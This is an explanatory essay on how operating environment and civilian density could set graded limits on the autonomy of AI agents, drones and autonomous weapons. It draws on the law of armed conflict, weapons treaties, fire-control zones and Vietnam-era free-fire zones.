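# How operating environment and civilian density should limit the autonomy of AI systems

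## What do autonomy, operating environment and civilian density mean?

Some rules let a machine act alone in one place but require a person's approval in another. These rules make the machine's autonomy depend on its operating environment. Autonomy is how much the machine may decide and do without a person approving the particular action. The operating environment is the physical or digital setting in which it acts, including the people and property there. The usual reason for such rules is civilian density, the number of civilians per unit of area, at a given time, whom the machine's actions could affect. Versions of this approach appear in the law of armed conflict, in aviation and in the permits for driverless cars. Whether it also suits AI software that acts on websites and accounts is a newer question.

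Some warships carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, the gun picks out targets by radar and fires without anyone approving each burst, because missiles arrive too fast for that. There may be no civilians for kilometres around. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts such guns among the autonomous weapons already in service. According to the paper, militaries mostly use these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and nearly always with an operator who watches and can call off the attack.

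A delivery drone flying over a city carries a parcel of a kilogram or two and is not meant to touch anyone. If a motor fails, the drone falls on whatever is below, which might be a roof or a school playground.

The last machine is a software agent, an AI system with no body that carries out tasks by acting on websites, accounts, files or other programs. A shop connects the agent to its customer database and lets it answer complaints, change addresses and pay refunds. One wrong instruction overnight could alter every record before anyone wakes up.

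Autonomy and danger are different things. The deadliest of these machines is also the most autonomous, yet it is arguably the safest for bystanders.

### Autonomy

A machine's autonomy depends on which decisions people have handed over to it, for how long, and what chance they still have to step in.

A description of a machine's autonomy should start with the decisions it makes, because the word "autonomous" describes whole machines poorly. A drone might hold its course unaided while an operator chooses where it lands. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, apply the word to particular functions instead. They worry much less about a weapon that tracks a target a person has identified than about one that finds the target itself and leaves the tracking to a person, although each has exactly one automated function. They treat autonomy as a sliding scale, as do Hepworth,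 Assaad and colleagues (2026) in *Meaningful Human Command*. Governments have argued for more than a decade over the point on that scale at which a weapon counts as autonomous.

Duration matters because the person who switches a machine on has to foresee what it will meet. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, notes that hours, days or even months can pass between activating an autonomous weapon and its use of force. The longer the gap and the wider the area, the less the user can predict. At the start of 2026, software agents mostly worked for much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work by Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more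 than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

Running time alone is a poor guide to autonomy, though. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a scheme for rating robots from the US standards institute NIST, point out that a washing machine completes a whole cycle without help, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous. They therefore rate the difficulty of the mission and the environment alongside independence from humans. This is sensible for comparing robots but awkward for writing rules, because a robot's combined rating goes up if it can cope with a harder environment, while the rule-maker wants to know whether it should have less freedom there. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can vary without changing the agent's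 abilities or surroundings.

Feng and colleagues also give the clearest account of the user's chance to step in. They sort agents by the user's role. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only at high-stakes moments, and an observer watches.

Approving an action beforehand and interrupting it midway are different forms of control, and people substitute one for the other. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Relying on interruption works for programming because someone can usually undo a bad edit. It would work less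 well for a burst of gunfire or an email to a customer, because the shots would be fired or the email sent before anyone interrupted.

These terms do not measure how capable a system is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales. It compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. Limits based on place apply to the second scale, so a drone that moves from a farm to a city has the same capabilities but less permission to use them.

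The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role, and even scales that look alike do not match. At level A2 in the scheme from Zheng and colleagues, the agent only gives advice, while at level A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it carries out consequential actions once a person has approved them. The meaning of a rule such as "no more than A2 in cities" would therefore depend on which scale was used.

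### Four features of an environment

"Complex environment" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the number of people present, how hard the scene is to interpret, how fast it changes, or how bad an error would be. People probably conflate these meanings because cities tend to combine all of them.

Operating environment and civilian density do not always vary together. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (Cunnington, White and de Mel, 2019) reproduces a table of terrain characteristics to describe the settings of simulated military missions. Urban terrain has many non-combatants and short detection ranges, while desert has few non-combatants and long detection ranges. Jungle has as few non-combatants as desert, but its detection ranges are as short as a city's. A rule based only on civilian density would therefore treat jungle like desert, and a rule based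 only on visibility would treat it like a city.

Huang and colleagues likewise separate how many features of a scene a robot can recognise from how quickly the scene changes. They also suggest measuring obstacle density as the number of obstacles in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 metres. Civilian density can be counted over the same area, but obstacle density counts things the robot has to detect and avoid, so a field of boulders could score as high as an area full of people.

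The speed at which an environment changes matters most when a person makes the judgement long before the machine acts. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring whoever activates an autonomous weapon to judge in advance every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That may be feasible on an empty sea, but an assessment made at noon is of little use by mid-afternoon in a street that fills up when the schools close.

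How bad an error would be depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that submits changes to a software repository, where the earlier version survives, with one that issues control commands to an industrial chemical process. The second might deserve tighter limits even if very few people are near it. Anthropic sampled nearly a million uses of tools by AI agents, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The company also had its own model score groups of actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Looking up and displaying patients' medical records got 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders got 1.7 and 7.6. These scores are rough and come from a model that saw each action in isolation, so they are useful mainly for comparison. Still, the medical case resembles that of the shop's database, and it shows how an agent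 can endanger people without being near them.

The ship's gun has few civilians around it and a target that looks like little else in the sky, but the scene changes within seconds and a mistake could bring down an airliner. It would rank as the safest of the three machines if we considered only civilian density, and as the worst if we considered only the severity of a mistake.

### Exposure

The number of people present affects the danger in a simple way. Write H for the expected number of people harmed in one task. Then

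H = D × A × p

where D is the number of people per square kilometre, A is the area in square kilometres in which the machine could do harm during the task, and p is the chance that any one exposed person comes to harm. D × A is just a headcount of the people within range. Armed forces use a formula of the same family before a strike.

Suppose a district has 1,000 people per square kilometre, the task puts 0.5 square kilometres within range, and p is 1 in 10,000. There are 500 people within range, and H is 0.05. On average, one person comes to harm in every twenty such tasks. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the headcount drops to 5 and H to 0.0005, or one person in 2,000 tasks. The machine is no better than before, and the expected harm is a hundred times smaller. (Half a square kilometre may sound like a lot for a parcel drone, but a strip 20 metres wide along a 25-kilometre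 flight covers exactly that.)

H is an average, so it doesn't show how harm is distributed across tasks. A p of 1 in 10,000 could mean scattered, unrelated injuries, or it could mean that one task in 1,000 goes wrong and hurts a tenth of everyone within range. H is 0.05 in both cases, but in the second, 50 people are hurt at once after a long run of tasks in which no one was. H also gives a bruise and a death the same weight, so anyone who uses it first has to decide what "harm" includes.

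The weakest assumption in the comparison is that p is the same in the city and on farmland, since p may change with the environment. Clutter can confuse sensors, and the ICRC warns that the risk of an autonomous weapon striking the wrong person or object may grow with the complexity of its surroundings. If p were three times as high in the city, H there would be 0.15 and the gap between the two places would be 300-fold. But if most people in the city were indoors, sheltered by roofs, and p fell to 1 in 50,000, H would be 0.01 and the gap only 20-fold. Density alone can therefore understate or overstate the difference between two places, and only data on p can show which.

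For the software agent, square kilometres mean nothing. What survives of the formula is the headcount: how many customers could one action touch?

### Graded limits

A graded limit is a rule that allows less autonomy as the risk to people in the environment rises. The simplest thing to limit is area. If a regulator accepts an H of at most 0.01 per task for flights without human approval, the largest permitted area is A = H / (D × p). With p at 1 in 10,000 everywhere, that is 10 square kilometres over the farmland and 0.1 square kilometres over the district. The drone's 25-kilometre flight is well within the limit over the farmland, but over the district it would have to be shortened to 5 kilometres or receive human approval.

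Time has part of its effect through the same term, since a moving machine covers less ground in ten minutes than in an hour. A shorter period also keeps the operator's information about the scene current, which matters wherever D or p can change quickly.

A rule-maker can also limit the kinds of action a system may take. The shop could let its agent read records and draft refunds but not delete anything. This is different from supervising the agent more closely. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator. It may run unsupervised all day, and so have high autonomy, but it can do almost nothing. An agent that has many tools but keeps checking with its user has low autonomy, though it can do much more. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows for both kinds of limit, with caps on value as well as requirements for approval.

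Finally, human approval lowers p to the extent that the person catches errors. It also takes time, which is not always available. No one can approve each burst of the ship's gun before the missile lands, so the crew has to rely on the other measures. In the methods that SIPRI describes for existing weapons, people likewise set in advance where and for how long the system may operate and which types of target it may engage. Air-defence crews also use radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft out of the area, which lowers D without changing the weapon's autonomy.

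## What does the law of war require when civilians are near a target?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), allows armed forces to attack a military target when civilians are nearby, but it restricts how they do so and sometimes forbids the attack. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under the principle of proportionality, they must not attack a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The rules on precautions require them to check the target and keep civilian harm as low as feasible, even when the attack would be proportionate.

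The Protocol does not mention autonomous machines, but these rules apply to any weapon. An "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary in offence or defence, so firing a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles is also an attack. But the detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land. For an airliner near a warship, the Protocol adds a looser duty to take "all reasonable precautions" and otherwise leaves the law of naval and air warfare unchanged.

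### States outside the treaty

The United Nations' *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024) lists 174 parties to the Protocol as of June 2024. A year later there were 175. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign.

These states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Azerbaijan, for instance, told the United Nations that it is not a party to the Protocol but carries out the customary obligations the Protocol codified. The ICRC counts distinction, proportionality and the precautions in attack as customary law. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) finds that proportionality also binds the parties to civil wars, and *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020)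 treats the main precautions as binding on every state.

The rule on doubt is less clear-cut. Under the Protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. The ICRC attributes that presumption to the Protocol and describes the general duty more loosely, as assessing whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

### The same truck in a desert and beside a market

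Suppose an enemy truck carries a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. One week it is parked in a desert with nobody else for kilometres around, and the next beside a market.

The truck is a lawful target in both places. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar normally meets this definition by its nature. The shoppers are civilians, and under Article 50 the crowd keeps its protection even if a few soldiers are in it. The attacker may aim at the truck but not at the market. A separate rule forbids treating several targets spread through a town as a single target.

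Identification may be harder beside the market, where the truck could turn out to be a television crew's van with a dish on the roof. Under Article 52, attackers who are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, must presume that it is not contributing to military action. The rule would probably cover the van. The Protocol does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption, which is a problem for a machine that works with probabilities. If a well-calibrated recognition program identifies radars with 90% confidence, about one in ten will be something else, and the Protocol does not settle whether that counts as doubt.

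In the desert, Article 57 requires little more than verifying the target. Beside the market, it might require a smaller warhead, a strike at night when the stalls are shut, or a few hours' wait in case the truck drives off. If destroying a different radar would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, the attacker must choose that one. Attackers must also give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Circumstances probably don't permit a warning here, because the truck's crew would hear it too.

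The rule of proportionality also requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. In the desert, the expected harm is close to zero, so almost any real advantage justifies the strike. At noon beside the market, the attacker might expect twenty civilian deaths, which would be much harder to justify if the target is a backup radar than if it is the radar that protects a whole front.

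The legal standard is the same in both places, and only the facts differ. A graded limit on autonomy, by contrast, would give a machine less freedom beside the market from the start, however valuable the radar was.

The enemy has duties too. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to move civilians away from them. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, describes these as duties to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Article 51 forbids using the presence of civilians to shield a target. If the enemy parked beside the market for that reason, it broke the law, but the attacker still has duties towards the shoppers. Stronger legal protection for the market therefore gives an army that ignores the ban more reason to park there. Tighter limits on autonomous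 weapons near civilians could make this problem worse.

### Why proportionality contains no number

The legal test is whether the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol does not define "excessive" and gives no ratio. A fixed cap on deaths, though easier to apply, would allow deaths below the cap for a trivial gain and might forbid a strike that ended the shelling of a city. No common unit exists for deaths, injuries, ruined homes and military advantage, so a ratio could not be calculated.

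The expected harm H from the earlier formula could be part of the civilian harm that is weighed against military advantage. But even an H of 0.05 could be excessive if striking the target offered almost no military advantage. H also leaves out property damage and, in the earlier calculation, harm to people outside the weapon's range. The ICRC counts all indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, such as harm to patients if a strike would cut the power to their hospital.

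Military advantage is no easier to measure. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should consider the advantage of the attack as a whole. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but a lot as part of a raid on an air-defence network. The ICRC accepts this approach when the strikes belong to a concerted attack with defined limits. If the strikes are unrelated, the attacker has to justify each one separately.

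This vagueness makes the rule hard to teach to a machine. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a targeting system would have to learn from precisely labelled examples, which are almost impossible to produce when the law is vague. He also suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate, since it leaves room for context and expert judgement.

### What the attacker could know

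The words "expected" and "anticipated" make proportionality a judgement about a forecast. The CCDCOE explains that attackers must make this judgement beforehand, by the standard of a reasonable military commander, and that nobody may judge it in hindsight. The law excludes hindsight because commanders can obey only a rule they can apply before firing. A strike does not become unlawful if a bus that no one could have foreseen turns into the street a second before impact. But firing at a radar in a crowded market for a trivial gain is unlawful even if the warhead fails to explode and nobody is hurt.

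The precautions depend on the same kind of knowledge. When Algeria ratified the Protocol in 1989, it declared that feasible precautions are those that the circumstances, information and means available at the time allow (the text is in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database). This doesn't excuse an attacker who avoids looking, because in the ICRC's interpretation, commanders must do everything feasible to gather up-to-date information until launch and, where possible, during the attack.

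### When a judgement goes out of date

A careful judgement can be wrong by the time the weapon strikes, so Article 57 requires attackers to call off or pause a strike if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. An operator who guides a missile by camera may be able to steer it away, but nobody can recall an artillery shell. Jensen accepts that for some weapons the duty can apply only until launch. However, a shell is usually in the air for no more than a minute or two, so the gunner's information has little time to become outdated.

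Autonomous weapons can stretch this delay to hours. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that circles over a chosen area and attacks enemy radars, can fly for up to nine hours, according to an account that Jensen quotes. Suppose a commander launches such a weapon at 4 a.m., when the market is empty. At 10 a.m., 400 people are among the stalls, and the truck's crew switches on the radar. The commander's civilian count was right at launch, but it is now six hours old.

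The commander could have foreseen this crowd, because the market opens every morning. In the ICRC's interpretation, the commander would therefore have to judge the strike by the crowd at 10 a.m. or make sure the weapon shut down before the stalls opened. The commander could foresee other changes only in general terms. Displaced families might camp near the truck on any day of a war, or the truck might drive from the desert to the market.

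The target's status can change as well. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection within seconds. A military radar's status is much more stable, so the ICRC considers such objects less risky for autonomous weapons to attack. But the number of civilians near them can still change.

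The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but the article doesn't specify to whom, so it is unclear whether the duty applies when nobody is monitoring the attack. If the circling munition has no link to its operator, the operator may never learn that the market has filled up.

### Does a person have to judge each attack?

Jensen, a law professor, argues that the existing rules are enough. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to do it. He relies partly on disagreement among states. In 2019, Greece and Germany said the law requires some human control over the selection of targets, while Britain argued that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable. Paul Ney, the US Defense Department's general counsel, said that year that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating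 a weapon manually. He saw human control as a means of protecting civilians and following the law, and thought a machine that did this better would serve the same purpose.

The Protocol places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen argues that this phrase covers commanders at every level, including those who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so people remain responsible even when a machine selects the target. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot drops a bomb through cloud without ever seeing the target. The pilot relies on the aircraft's computer and on colleagues who checked the target earlier.

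This example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target. It does not show that the judgment can be skipped, because a targeting team that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target before the pilot took off. A munition that searches for anything matching a radar's signal may strike a truck beside a market without anyone in the chain of command having considered that particular truck and its surroundings.

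Jensen's position is also conditional. He leaves open whether machines will ever be able to weigh proportionality, and he accepts that no state may field an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the rules. He thinks states should determine whether a new weapon can comply in the legal review they carry out before adopting it.

In the ICRC's view, the users of an autonomous weapon must comply with the law, not the weapon itself, because states and armed groups are abstract entities that can comply only through what people decide and do. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It therefore asks that person to make a judgement in advance rather than approve each strike.

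Part of this reasoning is circular. The ICRC says the attack starts at activation partly because humans must make the legal assessment and cannot make it later, but Jensen disputes that humans must make it. The comparison with landmines supports the ICRC's position better, because a 1996 treaty already applies several similar rules from the moment someone lays the mine. The ICRC also cites a 2019 statement by a group of government experts that human judgement is "essential" to lawful use, but that wording leaves open whether the judgement must cover each strike.

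Suppose the munition over the market carries a camera, detects the crowd at 10 a.m. and holds its fire. Jensen requires autonomous weapons to be able to cancel an attack on evidence from outside or from their own sensors, so for him this could fulfil the duty to take precautions. The ICRC would consider the camera useful, but it does not accept that technical features alone satisfy that duty. If another available weapon would let a person step in and reduce the harm to civilians, the attacker might have to use that one. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, which is one reason it wants a new treaty.

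## Which rules already restrict weapons by place?

Proportionality requires commanders to weigh the danger to civilians separately for each strike. A few other rules restrict a weapon or a method of attack in advance wherever civilians are concentrated. The strictest forbids dropping firebombs on targets among civilians. Looser rules cover mines, the bombardment of whole districts and explosive weapons in towns. Armies also draw their own zones on maps, and in some of these soldiers have more freedom to fire.

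### Incendiary weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, has separate protocols for different weapons, and each state chooses which to join. Protocol III forbids the use of air-delivered incendiary weapons, such as napalm bombs, against any military objective "located within a concentration of civilians". It makes no exception for valuable targets or for strikes that the attacker expects to harm nobody. For example, a pilot might lawfully bomb an enemy radar truck in an inhabited town with explosives, but could not lawfully use napalm.

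A concentration of civilians can be permanent or temporary. The protocol's examples include inhabited parts of cities, refugee camps, columns of evacuees and groups of nomads. The forbidden area therefore changes as people move, and a patch of desert is part of it only while refugees camp there. The protocol sets no minimum number or density of people and doesn't specify how near the crowd a target has to be to count as "within" it, so in practice the attacking force decides.

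The rule for incendiary weapons fired from the ground is weaker. An army may use them if the target is "clearly separated" from the concentration of civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions to confine the fire to the target. The wording is odd, since the target has to be both within the concentration and clearly separated from it. A barracks in large grounds inside a city might qualify. *Incendiary Weapons* (2023), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls the distinction between air and ground arbitrary, because the burns are horrific either way. It counted 117 states parties to the protocol in May 2023.

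The United States joined in 2009 but reserved the right to use incendiary weapons among civilians where it judged they would do less harm than the alternatives. One example is a store of biological weapons, which intense heat could destroy but an ordinary bomb might scatter. Several European governments objected to the reservation. The example is a fair argument against absolute rules based on place, because the forbidden weapon may occasionally be safer. But the reservation also lets commanders make that judgement in the places where the drafters had decided they should not.

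Most of the recent disputes concern white phosphorus, which burns on contact with air. Protocol III covers only weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and armies say they use white phosphorus for smoke and light. Ibbotson and Shang (2025) therefore read the protocol as excluding it. In *Uncontrolled Burn*, a Human Rights Watch report, Docherty (2026) agrees that this gap exists and wants states to close it. She documents 23 verified incidents in which Israeli forces used white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. In her view, airbursting white phosphorus munitions over populated areas is unlawful even if the protocol doesn't cover them, because it is indiscriminate.

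Closing the gap would have a limited effect. Israel has not joined Protocol III, and armies often fire white phosphorus from artillery, to which only the weaker rule for ground-launched weapons would apply. In November 2026, several countries at the convention's review conference called for dedicated discussions of incendiary weapons, but the conference rejected the idea after a small number of others opposed it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal.

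### Mines

Mines resemble autonomous weapons more closely than napalm does, because nobody approves each explosion. The CCW's Amended Protocol II of 1996 lets an army lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and that is fenced or otherwise closed to civilians. Before leaving, the army must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept these duties. The army is excused from these duties only if enemy action makes compliance impossible.

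Outside such a perimeter, the mines must destroy or disable themselves within a set time. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. If an army laid 10,000 of these mines across farmland, up to 1,000 could fail to destroy themselves in the first month, and up to 10 could still maim someone after four months.

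The protocol also makes an exception for mines that spray fragments in one direction. An army can use them without the fence or the timer for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

An army can therefore limit where its mines are, how long they work, or both. In the earlier formula for expected harm, the fence brings D, the density of civilians, close to zero. The timer doesn't change D but shortens the period in which anyone can step on a mine. The army still decides where the perimeter runs, but outsiders can see a fence, whereas they can't inspect a commander's opinion about what counts as a concentration of civilians.

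The perimeter rule applies only to mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, which creates a gap like the one for white phosphorus. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Austria's understanding that a mine meant for vehicles is not in this category, even if it has an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The rule would not require a fence around such a mine, even though it could kill a bus full of civilians. Under both protocols, whether the restriction on place applies depends on what the designer intended, which may have little to do with the danger to people nearby.

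Most states have gone further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the 1997 Ottawa treaty. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. All six still belong to Amended Protocol II, so the older rule about fences and timers matters again on Russia's borders.

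It is hard to tell how well that rule works. According to UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025), mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, 90% of them civilians. But these figures include casualties from leftover shells and from mines that armed groups laid without fences, so they are weak evidence about minefields that comply.

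### Bombing a whole district

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attacker to bombard, with any weapon, several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as if they were one, when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians or civilian objects. Air forces routinely did this in the Second World War, when they treated whole industrial districts as single targets. Under the rule, if the enemy had radar trucks in three different streets, an attacker could strike each truck but could not flatten the neighbourhood to be sure of hitting them all. The ICRC considers the rule customary law.

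Because the article mentions civilian objects, it still protects a town after the residents have fled. The ban on air-dropped napalm might not, since it applies only where people are concentrated.

The Protocol gives no distance at which two targets become clearly separated. At the conference that drafted it, the United States took "clearly separated" to mean at least far enough apart for an attacker to strike them separately. On that reading, the rule becomes stricter as weapons become more accurate. Two radars 200 metres apart might count as one target for a bomber that misses by 500 metres, but as two for a missile that lands within five. The rule would therefore give an army with crude rockets more latitude than one with accurate rockets, which makes little sense from the residents' point of view. Proportionality and the ban on indiscriminate weapons would still restrain the army with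 crude rockets.

### Explosive weapons in populated areas

The broadest and weakest of these rules is the 2022 *Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians*, in which governments promise to adopt policies that help to avoid civilian harm, including "restricting or refraining, as appropriate, from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas". The promise covers ordinary bombs, shells and rockets, and applies when their use may be expected to harm civilians or civilian objects. This threshold is lower than in the law of proportionality, because the harm does not have to be excessive.

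However, each government decides what is "appropriate", so it could forbid heavy artillery in cities or only ask its gunners to use smaller shells. The declaration is not a treaty, and its endorsers acknowledge in it that no general prohibition on explosive weapons exists. They also promise to consider reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, to assess the damage after attacks where feasible, and to publish data on civilian harm "where feasible and appropriate".

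The political declaration on explosive weapons was a compromise. Acheson's *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration* (2021) describes a dispute over whether it should cover all use of these weapons in populated areas or only indiscriminate use. The narrower version would have added very little, since indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. The final text does not define a populated area. The ICRC gives the term the same meaning as Protocol III's "concentration of civilians", and *Safeguarding Civilians* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, 2022), a guide to interpreting the declaration, has a chapter on the term.

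Eighty-three countries adopted the declaration in Dublin in November 2022, according to the Government of Ireland's *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare*. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, counted 90 supporters after a conference in Costa Rica three years later. Common Dreams (2022) reported that Russia, China, India and Israel did not join in 2022.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also did not endorse the declaration, according to INEW, an international network that campaigned for it. The same four states later left the mine-ban treaty. Ukraine told the Dublin meeting that it supported the principles but could endorse the text only after the war. States that expect to fight on their own territory seem reluctant to limit the weapons they can use there, even though the limits would also protect their own civilians.

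There is little evidence that the declaration has changed how armies fight. The Explosive Weapons Monitor, a research project, found that explosive weapons harmed civilians or civilian infrastructure in at least 65 countries, territories and maritime locations in 2025. Its report names eight endorsing states whose forces reportedly used explosive weapons that harmed civilians that year, including the United States, Turkey and Nigeria, according to Common Dreams (2026). This doesn't prove that any of them broke their promise, because they agreed to restrict such weapons "as appropriate", a standard that is very hard to violate.

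The death toll is no better as a test. Recorded civilian deaths from explosive weapons fell from 28,600 in 2024 to 22,600 in 2025, but Humanity & Inclusion's *Explosive Weapons Killed More Than 22,600 Civilians in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026) attributes almost all of the drop to ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon. In Ukraine, the United Nations (2026) counted more than 2,500 civilians killed and 12,000 injured in 2025, a 31% rise from 2024.

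### Zones that restrict fire

Commanders can set stricter limits than the law does and apply them to specific places. The simplest tool is a no-strike list, which in American practice names protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. A building is listed because of what it is, so a school stays on the list even when the pupils have gone home.

A no-strike list protects a building only if it reaches the people who fire. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off early for an urgent mission without the list. They mistook the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized.

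Nobody may fire into a no-fire area, or let the effects of fire reach it, unless the headquarters that created the area approves the mission or troops inside have to defend themselves. Units may fire into a restrictive fire area within stated limits, such as a ban on a certain type of shell. They must coordinate with the headquarters that created the area before exceeding those limits.

These areas work much like a graded limit on autonomy, but for soldiers rather than machines. How far a unit can act on its own judgement depends on where it is firing, and beyond that limit it has to involve someone else. But commanders also draw these areas to protect their own patrols, so the boundaries may be unrelated to where civilians live.

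### Zones that loosen it

Other zones remove a coordination step before firing. Under current American doctrine, any unit may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that established the area. A kill box does much the same for a block of airspace and the ground below. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition planners divided the battlefield into a grid of boxes 30 miles on each side and sent aircraft to hunt for Iraqi forces in them.

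The step these zones remove exists mainly to stop friendly forces from hitting one another. Pilots in a kill box still have to identify their target and consider civilians nearby. They cannot safely infer much from the box itself, since a square of that size covers 900 square miles and may contain both empty desert and a village.

Navies have made bolder claims for exclusion zones, areas of sea that a warring state tells others to avoid. In the Second World War, German submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning in zones Germany had declared. The Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that Admiral Karl Dönitz's order to do this was illegal, but it did not base his sentence on this breach, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk ships on sight.

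The San Remo Manual of 1994, in which naval and legal experts restated the law of naval warfare, allows exclusion zones at sea only as an exceptional measure. A state must announce the zone publicly, make it no larger and keep it no longer than military necessity strictly requires, and respect neutral states' rights to use the sea. The same law applies inside and outside the zone. The manual is not a treaty, though, and the state at war makes the first decision about what is necessary.

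During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared that it would treat any unauthorised ship or aircraft within 200 nautical miles of the islands as hostile. On 2 May, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside this zone, killing 323 people. The sinking is still controversial, but an enemy warship is a lawful target inside or outside such a zone. By the San Remo Manual's reasoning, a neutral fishing boat does not become a target merely by entering one.

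### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces declared large areas free-fire zones, where troops could shell and bomb without the usual clearance. South Vietnamese officials were supposed to approve each zone, on the assumption that friendly civilians had left. In late 1965, the American command renamed them "specified strike zones", but soldiers kept using the old name.

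The assumption that everyone had left was often wrong. Some villagers never received the warning, and others stayed for their crops or came back from the camps. Yet veterans and villagers described troops who treated anyone they could not identify in a zone as the enemy and shot at people moving after curfew without checking who they were. The decision to let units fire without clearance had led troops to assume that everyone still there was an enemy.

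Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, shows how quickly the information went out of date. American troops removed about 6,000 people from the Iron Triangle, an area north of Saigon, and destroyed their villages. Two days after the operation ended, Bernard Rogers, an American general, flew over the area and saw many people walking or riding bicycles who looked to him like Viet Cong guerrillas. They may have been, but some could have been villagers returning home, and the order to leave made the two harder to tell apart.

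Nobody knows how many civilians died because of these zones. Guenter Lewy, a political scientist who generally defended the American conduct of the war, estimated that roughly 220,000 civilians were among the people whom American and South Vietnamese forces killed and counted as enemy dead, about a third of the total. His estimate covers the whole war, so it doesn't show how many died because of the zones. But it suggests that officials could not have found the error from their count, because they recorded dead villagers as dead soldiers.

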